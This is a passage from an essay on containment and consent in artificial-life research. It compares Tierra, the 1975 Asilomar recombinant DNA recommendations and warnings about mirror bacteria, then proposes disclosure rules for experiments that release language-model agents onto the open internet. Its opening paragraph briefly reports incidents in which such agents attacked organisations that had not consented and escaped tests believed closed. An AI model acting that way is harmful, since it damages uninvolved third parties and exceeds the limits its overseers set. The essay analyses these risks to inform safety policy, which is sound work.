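Unlike Tierra's organisms, these agents had general-purpose tools and abilities learned in training, so they could plan a sequence of actions whose early steps brought no immediate benefit. They also were not an evolving population with inherited mutations, as Tierra's organisms were. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that Tierra would have escaped. They are much better evidence that capable researchers can be wrong about whether a test is closed, and they are directly relevant to experiments that release language-model agents as artificial life. The organisations that the agents attacked had not agreed to take part.

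### Rules for other dangerous replicators

Biologists faced a similar question when they learned to combine DNA from different species. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that researchers plan containment as part of each experiment, match its strength to the estimated risk, and combine physical barriers with biological ones, such as bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory. It also recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments, because no existing containment was good enough for them.

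Tierra's virtual machine was a close equivalent of the weakened bacteria recommended at Asilomar, but Asilomar is a less suitable model for consent than for containment. Most of those who decided there were scientists with an interest in continuing the research, and they accepted a risk on behalf of people who weren't present. The following year, the United States government issued guidelines for the research it funded, which at least gave the rules an authority outside the field.

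Scientists took a stricter line on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that such bacteria might evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not control their numbers. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They didn't think containment would be enough, because a single failure might be irreversible. Some of these scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

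The two cases suggest grading digital experiments by what would happen if containment failed. An organism that needs Tierra's interpreter could not run outside it, so Asilomar's approach of matching barriers to risk seems appropriate. Native code that evolves and spreads by itself is closer to mirror bacteria, because it could reach people who never consented to the experiment and might be impossible to recall. Language-model agents don't all belong in one grade, because the danger depends on their abilities and what they can access.

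Laboratories that handle microbes already have a system of this kind. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) describes its parts, including safety officers, training, risk groups for organisms, and outside bodies that define safety levels. It also cautions that the existence of such rules doesn't prove that researchers widely follow them or that the rules do more good than harm.

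Artificial life doesn't appear to have anything comparable. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes the field's attention to ethics and safety as growing but still largely peripheral, and often concerned more with the moral status of artificial beings than with harm to people. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) says it aims to support "strong, ethical" research, but its *Code of Conduct* covers how members treat each other and has no rules on containing or releasing organisms. ALIFE 2026's *ALife Conference AI Policy* bars AI systems from being co-authors and requires authors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for their papers, but doesn't mention experiments on the open internet.

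The conference could also require anyone reporting an open-environment experiment to state who might be affected, what limits applied, who could stop it and who had reviewed the plan beforehand. This would not require a new institution. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) argues for independent scrutiny of the criteria by which people judge evolving AI, and the same reasoning applies to experimenters' judgements about their own safeguards. The requirement would apply only to people who wanted to publish. Spore.fun, for example, was a company's project, and its agents were already trading when Hu and Rong began collecting their posts.
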